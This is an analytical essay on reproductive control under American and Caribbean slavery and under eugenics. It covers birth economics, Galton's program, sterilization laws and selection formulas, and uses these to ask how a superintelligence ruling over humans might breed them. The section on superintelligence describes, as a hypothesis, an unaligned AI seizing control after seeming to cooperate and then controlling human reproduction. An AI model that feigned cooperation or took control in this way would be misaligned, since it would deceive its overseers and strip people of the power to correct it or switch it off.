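# Breeding for Numbers and Breeding for Traits: Two Kinds of Control over Human Reproduction, and Which an AI Might Follow

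## Slaveholders, eugenicists and the question about AI

Reproductive control is the power of one party over whether, when and with whom other people have children. Parents, churches and governments have all held some of it. Slaveholders in the Americas and eugenicists in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries held a great deal, and both groups left plenty of writing about what they wanted. Slaveholders gained another person to put to work or sell with every child that an enslaved woman bore. Eugenicists wanted some people to have more children and others to have none. These aims were different, although racial prejudice ran through both histories and the phrase "slave breeding" makes them sound like one practice. The difference is relevant to whether an artificial intelligence that took control of the world and kept human beings alive would breed them, and for what purpose.

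### Births under American slavery

Under English common law a child usually took the father's status, so colonial Virginians were unsure whether the children of Englishmen and Black women were slave or free. In December 1662 the Virginia General Assembly's *Negro womens children to serve according to the condition of the mother* reversed the rule and made every child born in the colony "bond or free only according to the condition of the mother". Other slave jurisdictions had the same principle. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Civil Code of the State of Louisiana* (1825), the children of an enslaved mother, married or not, belonged to her master.

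Whoever owned a woman also owned her children. This was true whether the father was her husband, a man from a neighboring farm or the owner himself, so a man could gain property by raping a woman he owned.

Owners also had power over whether enslaved couples could marry and stay together. In *Girod v. Lewis* (1819), a Louisiana court held that enslaved people could marry with their masters' consent, but that the marriage had no civil effect until they were free. Marriage therefore gave a couple no protection against sale. *Hidden Voices*, the Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's online history of enslaved women, cites historians' estimates that the long-distance slave trade within the United States broke up one in three enslaved marriages and took one in five children from their parents.

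According to Encyclopedia Virginia's *Slave Sales*, enslavers sold more than 1 million people from the Upper South, mostly Virginia, to the Lower South between 1790 and 1860. It is less certain how many of the people forced to move were actually sold, because some owners moved west and took whole plantation groups with them. *Slavery*, a chapter by Engerman, Sutch and Wright in *Historical Statistics of the United States*, reports widely varying estimates, the most recent of which divide the forced migration about equally between sale and removal with an owner.

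Births mattered more to owners once they could no longer lawfully buy people from abroad. *An Act to prohibit the importation of Slaves* (1807) made it illegal to bring anyone into the United States as a slave from January 1, 1808, but it left the domestic trade open. The captain of a coasting ship of forty tons or more could still carry people to market if he filed a list with each person's name, sex, age and height and swore that none of them had come from abroad since the ban. Encyclopedia Virginia notes that Virginia's enslavers had vigorously backed the ban. They stood to profit from it because the cotton gin had made cotton much easier to produce, and planters in the Lower South now had to buy enslaved people from domestic sellers like them.

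The enslaved population more than tripled over the next half century. These are the counts in the U.S. Census Bureau's table *United States* (2002), with the growth over each decade worked out from them:

| Census year | Enslaved people | Growth since the previous census |
|---|---|---|
| 1810 | 1,191,362 | – |
| 1820 | 1,538,022 | 29% |
| 1830 | 2,009,043 | 31% |
| 1840 | 2,487,355 | 24% |
| 1850 | 3,204,313 | 29% |
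| 1860 | 3,953,760 | 23% |

Over the whole period this comes to about 2.4 percent a year, fast enough to double a population in roughly 29 years. Smugglers brought in some people after 1808, but Engerman and colleagues attribute the growth almost entirely to natural increase, meaning more births than deaths. No other slave system in the New World had a comparable natural increase. Mainland North America received at most 8 percent of the captives traders shipped across the Atlantic, but by 1860 the United States held about half of the enslaved people in the hemisphere.

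The population could grow this way partly because it had similar numbers of men and women. Where the African trade stayed open, men typically outnumbered women by a wide margin. In the United States, men made up 51.2 percent of the enslaved population in 1820, and by 1840 the numbers of men and women were nearly equal. Many enslaved people were also taken from the states where they were born. Between 1810 and 1860, Virginia's enslaved population rose only from 392,516 to 490,865, while Mississippi's rose from 17,088 to 436,631.

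Enslaved people were a form of wealth to their owners. Engerman and colleagues put their total value at $291 million in 1805 and more than $3 billion in 1860. The total rose partly because there were more enslaved people and partly because the price of each person rose. In the cotton-growing states, enslaved people made up 44 percent of all wealth in 1859, more than any other kind of property.

These figures show that owners had a strong interest in births, but not how far owners caused them. A population with enough food and a balance of men and women can grow quickly without anyone forcing couples together. Historians still dispute how much of the American increase came from coercion, how much from rewards to mothers, and how much would have happened anyway.

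### Eugenics

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the inherited qualities of a human population by influencing who has children. The idea is at least as old as Plato, but the British statistician Francis Galton coined the word in 1883, from the Greek for "well-born". Galton divided the program into positive eugenics, which meant encouraging births among people eugenicists judged fit, and negative eugenics, which meant preventing births among those they judged unfit.

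By the 1920s the goal had followers across Europe and the Americas and in Russia, China and Japan, though they did not all want the same measures. The encyclopedia entry *Eugenics, History of* contrasts countries where eugenicists thought heredity was fixed, and so focused on selecting parents, with several Latin countries where they thought a better environment could improve heredity itself. In France, for instance, eugenics tended to mean care for mothers and infants. In Britain the movement achieved little beyond propaganda, and even a campaign to legalize voluntary sterilization failed. The Catholic Church opposed eugenics because it held that humans should not tamper with reproduction.

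The United States went much further. In 1907 Indiana became the first state to authorize compulsory sterilization of "criminals, idiots, rapists, and imbeciles". Twenty years later, in *Buck v. Bell*, the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's sterilization law. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court that society could stop people who were "manifestly unfit from continuing their kind". Support grew during the Depression, when states wanted to spend less on institutions for the disabled and mentally ill. By 1940, thirty-three states had legalized involuntary sterilization, according to *Eugenics, History of*.

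American authorities sterilized about 62,000 people over several decades. Nazi Germany, with roughly half the population, sterilized about 400,000 under a law it passed in 1933, soon after the regime took power. The regime also used positive measures, such as the *Lebensborn* program, which gave unmarried women whom the SS considered "racially valuable" a place to give birth. It went far beyond controlling births. It stripped Jews of citizenship, forbade them to marry "Germans", and killed mental patients and disabled people by starvation, gas and injection.

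The sterilization totals and the census figures measure different things, so comparing them directly would be a mistake. The census counted living people, most of whom owners were glad to have. The sterilization totals count people whom a government stopped from having children, or from having more, and nobody can say how many births that prevented. Slaveholders acted for private gain on people they held as property, while eugenic states acted under public law on their own citizens, for what officials took to be the good of later generations. Most of the people targeted by these states produced little that officials wanted, and officials would not have wanted more of them under any circumstances.

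### Two aims

Breeding for numbers means controlling births to produce more people, whoever their parents are, while breeding for traits means controlling births to change which inherited characteristics the next generation has.

Thomas Jefferson was thinking in numbers when he wrote in a letter that a woman who bore a child every two years was more profitable than the best man on the farm. He valued such a woman for how many children she had, regardless of any other trait of hers or their father's. In 1890 Galton proposed a scheme to breed for traits. Women students at Cambridge who stood out in physique and intellect would receive 50 pounds if they married before the age of twenty-six and 25 pounds at the birth of each child. Galton also wanted births, but from these women in particular. If he had offered the same money to every woman in England, the scheme would have been an ordinary pronatalist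 one, aimed at more births.

By these definitions, breeding for numbers is always pronatalist, but breeding for traits may enlarge a population, shrink it or leave its size unchanged. The Cambridge payments were meant to add births and Indiana's law was meant to prevent them, but both were meant to change the traits of the next generation.

Both definitions depend on the controller's aim and allow any method. An owner who forces an enslaved man and woman to have a child may simply want a child to sell, or may have picked the man for his size in the hope of large sons. An observer could not tell these aims apart from the act alone. The controller also doesn't have to be right about heredity. Eugenicists blamed inheritance for poverty and crime, often on poor evidence, but a sterilization program based on a false theory is still an attempt to breed for traits.

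### A superintelligence that keeps humans

Neither definition requires the controller to be human. It could be a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything, which several companies are openly trying to build. An AI is unaligned if its goals are not those its makers, or humanity, would want it to have, and the problem of preventing this is known as AI alignment. People might be unable to correct an unaligned superintelligence or switch it off. It could seize control suddenly after seeming to cooperate, or people could gradually hand over control as they came to rely on AI for work and decisions.

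Suppose this has happened, and the AI keeps human beings alive for some reason of its own. It would then control human reproduction more completely than any slaveholder or government ever did, and its control would come from its abilities rather than from property rights or law. How it used that control would depend on what it wanted from people.

The historical cases suggest a simple answer. If the AI valued human labor, it would be in the position of a slaveholder and would breed for numbers, because each additional worker would be worth something to it. If it valued particular human properties, such as intelligence, obedience or a certain appearance, it would be in the position of a eugenicist and would choose parents so that more of the next generation had them. If it valued neither, it would not breed people at all, because a new child would bring it nothing and would add to its upkeep,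 meaning everything a controller gives up to keep a person alive and under control, including other uses of the land and energy.

Each part of this answer rests on an assumption that needs checking. The first is that an AI with a use for human work would want more workers, as a cotton planter did. The second is that an AI that wanted people with particular properties would get them by selecting parents. The third is that an AI with no use for labor or for particular properties would have no other reason to want children born.

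The question also arises only if an AI comes to rule over living humans, which many researchers think will never happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three schools, and that outcome has little place in any of them. In the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much of the work that people do but never becomes powerful enough to overturn the existing order. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect superintelligence but think its operators will stay in charge of it, so the operators' values would be the ones that mattered. Only adherents of the extinction doctrine expect humans to lose control, and their most common prediction is that the AI would keep no humans, because it would eventually take the resources they live on for its own purposes.

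Experts disagree about how likely that is. Amadori and colleagues reproduce a list of their estimates of the risk of human extinction from losing control of a superintelligence. The estimates range from 0 percent, from Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, to more than 95 percent, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to study the danger systematically.

The extinction school does consider outcomes in which humans survive, usually in permanent subjugation or after civilization collapses. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others that Amadori and colleagues cite, describes a stranger version. In one of its endings, the ruling AI keeps bioengineered, human-like creatures, related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves, which sit in something like an office all day and approve of everything they see on their screens. The AI keeps them because their approval satisfies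 some of its drives, not because it needs their work.

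## Breeding for numbers: the slaveholder's calculation

Some slaveholders explained in writing why they wanted births. Five small children had died within a year on Jefferson's land in Virginia when he wrote to his plantation manager in January 1819, asking him to speak to the overseers (*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to Joel Yancey*). Jefferson thought the adults were dying of natural causes, but he feared that the children were dying because the overseers put field work first and left the women too little time for child care. He wanted the overseers to reverse these priorities: "it is not their labor, but their increase which is the first consideration".

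Jefferson wrote that Providence had made his financial interests and his moral duties "coincide perfectly", since a child raised every two years brought him more profit than the crop of his best laboring man.

The following year Jefferson explained the comparison to his son-in-law in *Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Wayles Eppes*. He thought it ruinous to stock a farm almost entirely with men. He counted a woman's children as "an addition to the capital", property that would last, and a man's crop as income that would be consumed within the year.

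The comparison was less simple than Jefferson made it look. A crop brought in money the same year, but an enslaved child brought in nothing for years, needed food and clothing in the meantime, and might die before doing any work. To know whether the child was worth more than the crop, an owner had to account for the delay, the expense, and the risk of death.

### What a birth was worth

The value of a birth to an owner can be written as a formula:

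V = s₂₀ × P / (1 + r)²⁰ − Σ sₜ × (cₜ − yₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ − L

V is the value of the birth on the day it happens. P is the price of a twenty-year-old, and s₂₀ is the chance that a newborn lives to that age. The middle term adds up the cost of raising the child from birth to age nineteen. In it, cₜ is the child's upkeep at age t, yₜ is what the child's work brings in, and sₜ is the chance that the child is still alive. L is what the birth costs the owner through the mother, mainly in lost work. The interest rate, r, is used to discount later amounts, which means reducing them to what they are worth today. At 6 percent, $100 due in twenty years is worth $31 today, because $31 lent at that rate would grow to $100 by then.

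The formula applies whether or not the owner meant to sell the child. The price of an adult was roughly the discounted value of everything that person would produce over a lifetime, less upkeep, so an owner who kept a grown child had an asset worth about what a buyer would have paid. Sutch (2018) points out in *The Economics of African American Slavery* that plantation owners who never sold anyone still grew richer as the number of people they held rose. The mother's wishes and suffering enter the formula only if they reduced the work or the number of children the owner got from her.

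In a master's essay in economics, *Investor Sentiment and the Price of Slaves in the U.S. South*, Mourier (2014) works out most of this for a boy born in 1840, in 1830 dollars and at 6 percent interest. The survival rates come from the economic historians Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman. Nearly a third of enslaved children died before their first birthday, and only 48.6 percent reached the age of twenty. Mourier estimates that a twenty-year-old man was worth $595. After allowing for the children who died and for twenty years of interest, that comes to $90 at birth.

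He then subtracts the cost of raising the boy from this figure. Basic upkeep is $19.57 a year. The boy starts to do a little useful work at five but doesn't cover his upkeep until he is twelve, when he brings in a surplus of about $12.50. By nineteen the surplus is about $25.60. Discounted and adjusted for deaths, the early losses exceed the later surpluses by $71. The newborn is therefore worth $19, about 3 percent of the price of a grown man, before counting any costs on the mother's side.

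Because $19 is a small difference between two much larger sums, modest changes in the assumptions have a large effect on it. The first row of this table gives Mourier's result. Each of the other rows recalculates it from his yearly figures with one assumption changed. The adult price stays fixed unless it is the assumption being changed.

| Assumption | Value of the newborn, before the mother's costs |
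|---|---|
| Mourier's figures for 1840 | $19 |
| Interest at 4 percent | $64 |
| Interest at 8 percent | −$10 |
| Every child lives to twenty | $86 |
| Upkeep halved for the first five years | $50 |
| An adult price of $1,000 | $80 |

In Mourier's example, the newborn becomes a liability at any interest rate much above 7 percent. Owners could earn close to 7 percent elsewhere, so the calculation depended heavily on how patient they were. Mourier probably overstates the cost of children, though, because he charges as much for a baby's upkeep as for a grown field hand's basic subsistence. In *Time on the Cross*, a much-disputed economic history of American slavery, Fogel and Engerman (1974) found that children began to earn more than they cost at about nine, three years earlier than in Mourier's example.

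The row on survival helps explain Jefferson's instructions to his overseers. About half of all children died before twenty, so an owner could gain a great deal by keeping more of them alive, and giving mothers some extra hours might have been a cheap way to do it.

How much a birth cost the owner in the mother's lost work is less certain. Mourier cites Fogel and Engerman's estimate that a woman's output fell by about 15 percent for roughly four months, or 5 percent of a year's work. The economist Noel Butlin assumed a loss of 25 percent of the year's output, and Mourier settles on 15 percent.

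One set of plantation rules, reproduced in the University of Texas' *The Economics of Slavery*, points to a larger loss. Women in the fifth month of pregnancy joined the nursing mothers' gang, where they did no plowing or lifting. Nursing mothers did about three-fifths of a full hand's work and left the field several times a day to feed their babies, less often as the year went on. If a full hand spent sixteen months in that gang, her owner lost more than six months of her work, worth nearly $60 at Mourier's figures for 1840. That is close to the $50 that the economists Alfred Conrad and John Meyer allowed for pregnancy and nursing together.

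Either sum is well above $19. If these figures are right, an owner in 1840 lost money on an average birth. Fogel and Engerman thought instead that the costs of pregnancy were a small fraction of a newborn's price in the last decades of slavery. The difference in dates may explain part of the disagreement. Adult prices were low around 1840 and much higher by 1860, when Mourier's estimate for a young man passes $1,000, so a birth could have become a good investment by then.

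These numbers count against Jefferson's claim. Mourier estimates that a prime field hand in 1840 earned his owner $70 a year after upkeep. A newborn worth $19 every two years comes to less than $10 a year. Jefferson did say a child *raised*, but even a child certain to reach twenty was worth only $86 at birth, or $43 a year. His claim holds only if one counts the full price of the grown child and ignores interest, which gives nearly $300 a year.

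But Mourier's figures describe cotton farming, and a man's work was worth less in Virginia. In the early 1830s a hired man cost about $62 a year in the Upper South and $127 in the Lower South, according to rates Evans collected in *Economics of American Negro Slavery* (1962). A Virginian could also sell a grown child into the better market of the Lower South, so the comparison is more favorable to Jefferson's claim in Virginia than it would be in Mississippi, though it still doesn't make him right.

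### How much of a woman's price was for her children

Buyers paid attention to whether a woman could have children. In *Preconception*, Ramey Berry (2017) describes the auction of Adeline, who stood on the block holding her ten-week-old son. Bidders saw him as proof that she was fertile.

It is harder to say how many dollars this added. Sellers rarely sold newborns separately or listed them separately on a bill of sale, so historians have had to estimate their price, and Mourier reports two estimates. Fogel and Engerman put a newborn at 5 percent of the price of a woman in her prime. Laurence Kotlikoff found that a mother sold with a one- or two-year-old child brought 10.4 percent more than a woman without one, which Mourier converts to about 7 percent at birth by allowing for infants who died. Kotlikoff's premium fell from 16.5 percent in the 1820s to zero in the 1830s.

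A buyer of a young enslaved woman was also paying for the children she was expected to have. Fogel and Engerman assumed that a woman of twenty had an even chance of giving birth in a given year and that this chance fell by about 5 percent a year until she was forty-two. A woman who lived through all those years would have 6.86 children on average. After allowing for early deaths and discounting later births at 6 percent a year, the expected births were worth about as much to a buyer as four births on the day of purchase. If each birth was worth 5 percent of the woman's price, children would account for about a fifth of what he paid, or nearly 30 percent at the higher estimate of 7 percent per birth. Both shares are upper limits because lost work and the costs of pregnancy have not been subtracted.

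The prices of men and women offer a rough check. Mourier says that women typically sold for about 10 percent less than men. Hummel, in *U.S. Slavery and Economic Thought*, reports a wider gap at age twenty-seven, when women's prices averaged 80 percent of men's. Fogel and Engerman thought that a woman at her most productive did about 80 percent as much field work as a man at his. She cost nearly as much to feed, so the profit from her field work alone should have been clearly less than 80 percent of the profit from his. The expected value of her children could explain why her price was not lower.

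This argument depends on an accurate estimate of her field work. Mourier cites a later study by Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode, who used the records of 114 plantations and found no statistically significant difference between men's and women's output before 1840, and a difference of only 11 percent afterward. If they are right, field work explains nearly all of a woman's price, and the value of her children explains little of it.

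Fogel and Engerman tried to separate the value of childbearing from the value of field work in an enslaved woman's price. They estimated what a child would earn over a lifetime beyond upkeep, used this to calculate what a woman's future births were worth at each age, and treated the rest of her price as payment for field work. In their estimates, childbearing was worth more in the newer cotton states than in the older eastern states, both in dollars and as a share of the price. The field work lost to a pregnancy was also worth more in the cotton states, but they estimated that the child's higher expected earnings outweighed this loss.

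In 1958, Conrad and Meyer had instead estimated the yearly return a buyer earned on the price he paid. For men, it was 5.2 percent on average land and 3.9 percent on the worn-out land of the Upper South, as Fogel and Engerman work it out. For women on average land, it was between 7.1 and 8.1 percent, depending on how many children they had. On this account, births kept slavery profitable on worn-out land, where crops no longer did. A planter on such land who owned both men and women could earn about 5.8 percent, nearly the 6 percent that Conrad and Meyer took as the going rate elsewhere.

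Butlin found serious mistakes in the figure for women. Conrad and Meyer's higher estimate required ten children per woman to reach adulthood, when the real average was probably under five. They also left out the cost of feeding children who died young, and overlooked that some mothers died before bearing all the children the estimate assumed. After these corrections, the return on women fell to 4.5 percent, lower than for men on the same average land.

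Most later economists agree that slavery was profitable, though not on how profitable. Sutch thinks the average return was most likely between 6 and 8 percent, and Fogel and Engerman estimated about 10 percent. Births could be valuable even though returns were ordinary, because buyers had already paid for the children they expected when they bought a woman. The economist Yasukichi Yasuba pointed out that the gain went to whoever owned women when the ban on importing slaves made the women's future children more valuable. Later buyers had to pay the seller for that gain.

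### How owners tried to get more births

Many owners seem to have done very little to raise the birth rate. Engerman even suggested that leaving couples alone might have been the best way to raise it. Sutch (1986), in *Slave Breeding*, accepts that this may have been true on some plantations but argues that owners on poor land could not always afford to wait. They had a strong financial reason to intervene where births were few.

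The mildest measures were rewards for mothers and lighter work during pregnancy and nursing. Owners also encouraged girls to marry young. Enslaved women typically had their first child two or three years after they became fertile, and about two years earlier than white women in the South. Sutch suggests that owners also pushed for early weaning, chiefly to get mothers back to the fields. Breastfeeding delays the next pregnancy, so early weaning would also have shortened the time between births.

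Owners wanted both crops and children, and these interests conflicted most over lighter work for pregnant women and mothers, since a rule that protected one could reduce the other. Jefferson wanted mothers to have more time for their children, and another owner's rules moved pregnant women to an easier gang. Yet Mourier notes that pregnant women often had to work in the field almost until the week of delivery.

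Some owners punished women who had too few children, broke up marriages that produced none, and forced new partners on childless women. A childless couple also had to fear that their owner would sell one of them. As Sutch observes, a woman's best defense against such interference was to marry early and have many children, as most enslaved women did. Owners could therefore benefit from threatening these measures without often having to use them.

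Djelid (2022), in *Dey jus’ puts a man and breedin’ woman together like mules*, uses the testimony of former slaves to show how far some owners went to control reproduction. In 1937 Louisa Everett described Jim McClain, the Virginia planter who had owned her and her husband Sam. McClain, with a bullwhip over his shoulder, ordered the two of them to have sex in front of him, and after that they counted as married. He did the same to couples he thought were not having children fast enough. Everett thanked God that her babies were "fine" and "big", and Djelid concludes that this is why McClain never forced another man on her. He wanted strong children as well as many of them.

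Owners could also influence births by deciding whom to keep. Sutch examined 2,588 slaveholding farms in the 1860 census and found that those with at least one enslaved woman had, on average, more than 1.2 women for every man, and more than 1.3 in the states that sold people to the cotton frontier. This fits Jefferson's advice to Eppes. A farm that needs a fixed number of adult workers will have more children if more of those workers are women. Farms in the selling states with two or three women for every man had over a third more children per adult than farms with equal numbers. Other economists looked for distorted sex ratios across whole states and found none, perhaps because the missing men were on small holdings nearby, often as the only enslaved person there.

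Sutch thinks only a minority of owners deliberately interfered in these ways, but enough did to raise the growth rate of the enslaved population. He believes most enslaved women escaped direct abuse of this kind, though all of them knew that an owner could legally inflict it.

### Buying adults or raising children

An owner who wanted more workers could also buy them. Planters in the British Caribbean relied on this for generations, and slave ships from Africa kept arriving there until the early nineteenth century.

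By Mourier's figures for 1840, an owner needed just over two births for every child who reached twenty. Raising one twenty-year-old at home cost about $470, including the upkeep of the children who died and interest over the whole period. If the owner also bore Conrad and Meyer's costs of pregnancy and nursing, the total was about $770. Any planter who could buy a healthy young adult for less would save money by buying, and would have the worker at once instead of waiting twenty years.

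These are American figures, but Caribbean planters faced the same comparison. According to Discovering Bristol's *The plantation economy*, planters before the 1760s usually found it cheaper to work people to death and import replacements than to look after the people they had. About one in three newly imported Africans died within three years. To have two workers after three years, a planter therefore had to buy three people, which raised the price per survivor by half, but most planters still thought it worth paying.

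Among enslaved people in Jamaica, deaths exceeded births. Without new arrivals, their population would have shrunk by about 3.6 percent a year in the early eighteenth century, according to Sheridan (1983). At that rate it would have halved in about nineteen years. Planters treated these deaths as a running expense of making sugar.

Buying enslaved people also made it harder to raise children later, because traders carried about two men across the Atlantic for every woman, according to the online history series History in Focus.

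Galenson (2009), in *The Atlantic Slave Trade and the Barbados Market, 1673–1723*, used auction records to show that as slave prices in the West Indies rose, so did the share of children among the captives traders brought there. A child took years to become fully productive, so buying one made more sense when adults were expensive.

When abolitionists seriously attacked the British slave trade in 1788, Caribbean planters took a new interest in births because they feared they would soon be unable to buy adults. They had wanted labor just as much in 1750. *Home-grown Slaves* (Turner, 2011) describes how planters in Jamaica changed enslaved women's work in the hope of more births.

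After Britain ended its slave trade in 1807, births could replace imported captives only slowly, because a child born the next year would not be twenty until 1828. Higman, a historian of Caribbean slavery, writes that the end of imports pushed the workforce away from the mix of people planters preferred. Planters could no longer choose new workers by age and sex. History in Focus adds that enslaved women faced more pressure and more conflict with the people who exploited them.

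Wanting labor did not by itself lead anyone to breed for numbers. A planter could want as many workers as possible and still have no interest in births if he had a cheaper way to get workers. An AI that wanted work done would have the same choice.

### When more births made sense

Before the United States ban on importing captives took effect in 1808, as Mourier explains, a planter would not value a newborn at more than it cost to bring an adult from Africa, after allowing for the years before the child could work and the risk that it would die first. After the ban, the limit was the price of an adult already in the country, which depended mostly on cotton. A rise in demand for cotton could then make every expected birth more valuable, because lawful imports could no longer bring the price back down.

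Owners also had to be willing to wait. Children cost more than they earned for their first nine to twelve years, and recovering the early losses took longer still. But a market in human beings made the wait easier to bear. Fogel and Engerman found that children had a positive price from birth, since buyers were paying for work they expected years later. An owner who needed money could therefore sell a mother with her baby and collect some of that value immediately.

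There also had to be work for the additional people. As the enslaved population grew on the older farms of the Upper South, owners had more workers than their land could use. Sutch argues that keeping them all would have cut into profits, so most owners sold people or bought more land. Much of the increase therefore went to the cotton states. An additional child could be worth a good deal to a Virginia slaveholder who had no work for the child, as long as slaveholders farther south needed workers.

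If demand had stopped growing, births would eventually have become unprofitable for slaveholders. According to Fogel and Engerman, if the price of a young adult had fallen below the cost of raising one and owners had expected it to stay there, they would have lost money on each new child and had reason either to free people or to prevent births. An owner who bred for numbers in the 1850s could therefore have become antinatalist without changing his aim.

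## Breeding for traits: the eugenicist's calculation

A slaveholder could put a price on a birth because he would own the child, but eugenicists, who owned no one, judged births by their effect on the whole population. Galton (1904), in *Eugenics*, told the Sociological Society in London that eugenics should lead the more useful classes to have more than their proportional share of the nation's children.

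### Galton's program

Galton needed a way to judge which people were better than others. He left moral character out as far as he could because he thought people would never agree about it. In a fable about animals in a zoo, he supposed that hunters and prey would quarrel over morals but would all agree that it was better to be healthy than sick, and vigorous than weak. He expected most people to accept a similar list of good qualities, including health, energy, ability, "manliness" and a courteous disposition. He did not want everyone to be alike. Artists could go on prizing artistic talent, and scientists truthfulness, and eugenics would give each group better specimens of its own kind.

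Galton's research plans were less neutral. He wanted investigators to classify the population by "civic usefulness" and find out how many children each class had contributed. He also wanted a register of "thriving" families, whose children had risen well above their former classmates. Comparing classmates allows for some differences in schooling but not for a family's money or connections, so he risked attributing the effects of those advantages to heredity.

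Eugenicists took their vocabulary, and much of their confidence, from farming. Galton described eugenics as "the science of improving stock" (quoted in Bodmer, Bailey and colleagues, 2021, *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher*). In the 1904 lecture he pointed to the large natural differences between dogs and argued that people vary just as much. The Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett wrote in an early genetics textbook that education is to man what manure is to the pea (quoted in Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026, *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*). Manure helps the plant that gets it but does not change its seeds, so Punnett thought lasting progress had to come from breeding.

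In 1904 Galton wanted the public to learn about heredity, and he thought social disapproval could prevent most unsuitable marriages, much as it discouraged some cousins from marrying. He did not ask for the power to choose people's mates, as a farmer does for his animals. He thought eugenics might eventually enter the national conscience "like a new religion", but warned that hasty action would discredit it.

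Later eugenicists were more willing to use money and law. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern genetics, supported family allowances as a form of positive eugenics. Bodmer and colleagues quote a letter in which he explained that allowances set at the right rate would make a larger family raise the living standard of competent parents and lower that of incompetent ones. Nazi Germany combined rewards with force. Slater reports in *Modern Tendencies in Eugenics* that the state gave newly married couples loans they could pay off by having children. People it marked for sterilization could avoid the operation only by staying in a hospital until they were too old to have children.

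### Why an extra birth could be a loss

Galton expected the nation to gain from this. If its average quality rose to the level of its better half, he said, the British would be less foolish and more provident, and better fitted for their "vast imperial opportunities". The people who were to have fewer children would gain only as members of the nation. In an essay for Econlib, the economists David Levy and Sandra Peart argue that eugenicists replaced the older utilitarian goal of the greatest happiness with a duty to create a new model person.

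This goal changes how one counts a birth. Suppose a population of N people has an average score of M on some trait, and a child is born who will score x. The average then changes by

(x − M) / (N + 1)

A child who scores below the average lowers it. In a village of 99 people with an average of 100, a child who scores 90 lowers the average to 99.9. The child may be healthy, happy and able to earn a living, but the formula includes none of that. A slaveholder, by contrast, added up the value of the people he held, so any child worth more than the cost of raising it increased his total.

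Many eugenicists thought more about public spending than about averages. In *The Case for Sterilization*, the American eugenicist Leon Whitney described the "undesirable elements in society" as a burden that grew as they multiplied. On this view, a birth was a loss if the child would cost taxpayers more than it contributed. This test can give a different result from one based on averages, since a child slightly below average who grows up to pay taxes lowers the average but leaves the public better off.

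Large families were not good in themselves under either calculation. Galton (1905) reprinted the lecture with comments from the press, and one commentator attacked Theodore Roosevelt for treating couples who wanted few children as traitors to their race. The commentator thought the real traitors were those who let the population swell until life became a harder struggle.

Fisher worried mainly about which families were large. He believed the classes with the most inherited ability had the fewest children, and he used this to explain the decline of civilizations such as Egypt and Babylon. Bodmer and colleagues report that later data did not support a simple pattern of fertility falling as intelligence scores rise. If they are right, the decline in inherited ability that Fisher wanted to reverse may not have been happening.

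### Selection, step by step

To change a trait by selection, a breeder starts with a population in which the trait varies and lets only some individuals have offspring. The offspring will differ from the old average only as far as the parents' advantage was inherited. Animal breeders predict the size of the change with the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S is how far the chosen parents' average stands above the average of the population they came from. R, the response, is how far their children's average stands above that same population average. The heritability, h², is the share of the trait's variation, within one population and environment, that comes from inherited differences. In this equation, h² includes only the effects that parents reliably pass on. It excludes effects that depend on a particular combination of genes, because a parent gives each child only half of his or her genes,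 which breaks up such combinations.

Suppose the heritability of height is 0.8, a common estimate for well-fed populations. If the people who have children are on average 10 centimeters taller than the average for their sex, S is 10 and R is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so their children will be about 8 centimeters taller than the previous generation. If the breeder selects only the fathers this way and takes mothers at random, S falls to 5 and R to 4.

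The response also depends on how many people the breeder excludes. The next table assumes that heights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7 centimeters, so about two-thirds of people are within 7 centimeters of the average for their sex. It also assumes that everyone allowed to reproduce has the same number of children.

| Who has children | Parents' average advantage | Response if heritability is 0.8 | Response if heritability is 0.4 |
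|---|---|---|---|
| The tallest tenth | 12.3 cm | 9.8 cm | 4.9 cm |
| The taller half | 5.6 cm | 4.5 cm | 2.2 cm |
| Everyone except the shortest 1 percent | 0.19 cm | 0.15 cm | 0.08 cm |

The last row resembles the sterilization programs, which prevented births only in a small group. This barely changes the average of a trait like height, because the average among the other 99 percent of people was already close to that of the whole population. A breeder who wants a large change has to stop most of the population from having children, or get a small part of it to have very many children.

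In the first example, the children's height advantage was 2 centimeters smaller than their parents'. This is regression toward the mean, which Galton himself studied. The parents were tall partly because of luck and good food, which their children did not inherit, but the children kept the inherited part. If these children marry among themselves and conditions stay the same, the grandchildren should also be about 8 centimeters above the original average. Facing History & Ourselves' *The Origins of Eugenics* is therefore mistaken when it concludes that eugenics could never improve a population if regression holds for humans. Collins points out in *Eugenics and regression to the mean* that, by the same argument, farm animals would still be the size they were in the Middle Ages.

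The equation also shows what Galton's hope would have required. In a bell curve, the average of the better half is 0.8 standard deviations above the overall average. If the heritability of "quality" were 0.5, the parents would need an average advantage of 1.6 standard deviations to produce that shift in one generation, so only about the top seventh of the population could have children. Breeding from the top half would produce it in two generations. Galton was right that such a shift would make rare ability much more common. The share of people at least three standard deviations above the old average would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 72.

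All this assumes that the breeder knows the heritability, and eugenicists tended to overestimate it. They inferred it from how similar relatives were, but relatives usually share a home and a diet as well as genes. The physician and geneticist Lionel Penrose made this criticism in the 1940s, according to *Eugenics and the Genetics Society*. He concluded that a slight improvement in the environment could easily outweigh the effect of a generation of selection. Going by the last row of the table, better food that added one centimeter to everyone's height would do as much as six or seven generations of preventing the shortest 1 percent from having children.

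### Why rare recessive conditions persist

Many eugenicists thought that, unlike height, "feeble-mindedness" (their term for mild intellectual disability) came from a single recessive gene. Everyone has two copies of such a gene, one from each parent, and a recessive condition appears only in people with two faulty copies. People with one faulty copy, called carriers, don't have the condition, but on average they pass the faulty copy to half of their children.

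If a share q of all copies of the gene are faulty, and people choose partners without regard to the gene, then a share q² of the population has the condition and 2q(1 − q) are carriers. When q is 0.1, a group of 100 people has one affected person and 18 carriers. Together they have 20 faulty copies, but the affected person has only two. Preventing every affected person from having children therefore leaves nine-tenths of the faulty copies in people who can still have children.

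The other 99 people have 198 copies of the gene, of which 18 are faulty. The new frequency is 18/198, or 1/11, which is the same as q/(1 + q). Repeating the step shows that if no affected person has children, the frequency after n generations is

q / (1 + nq)

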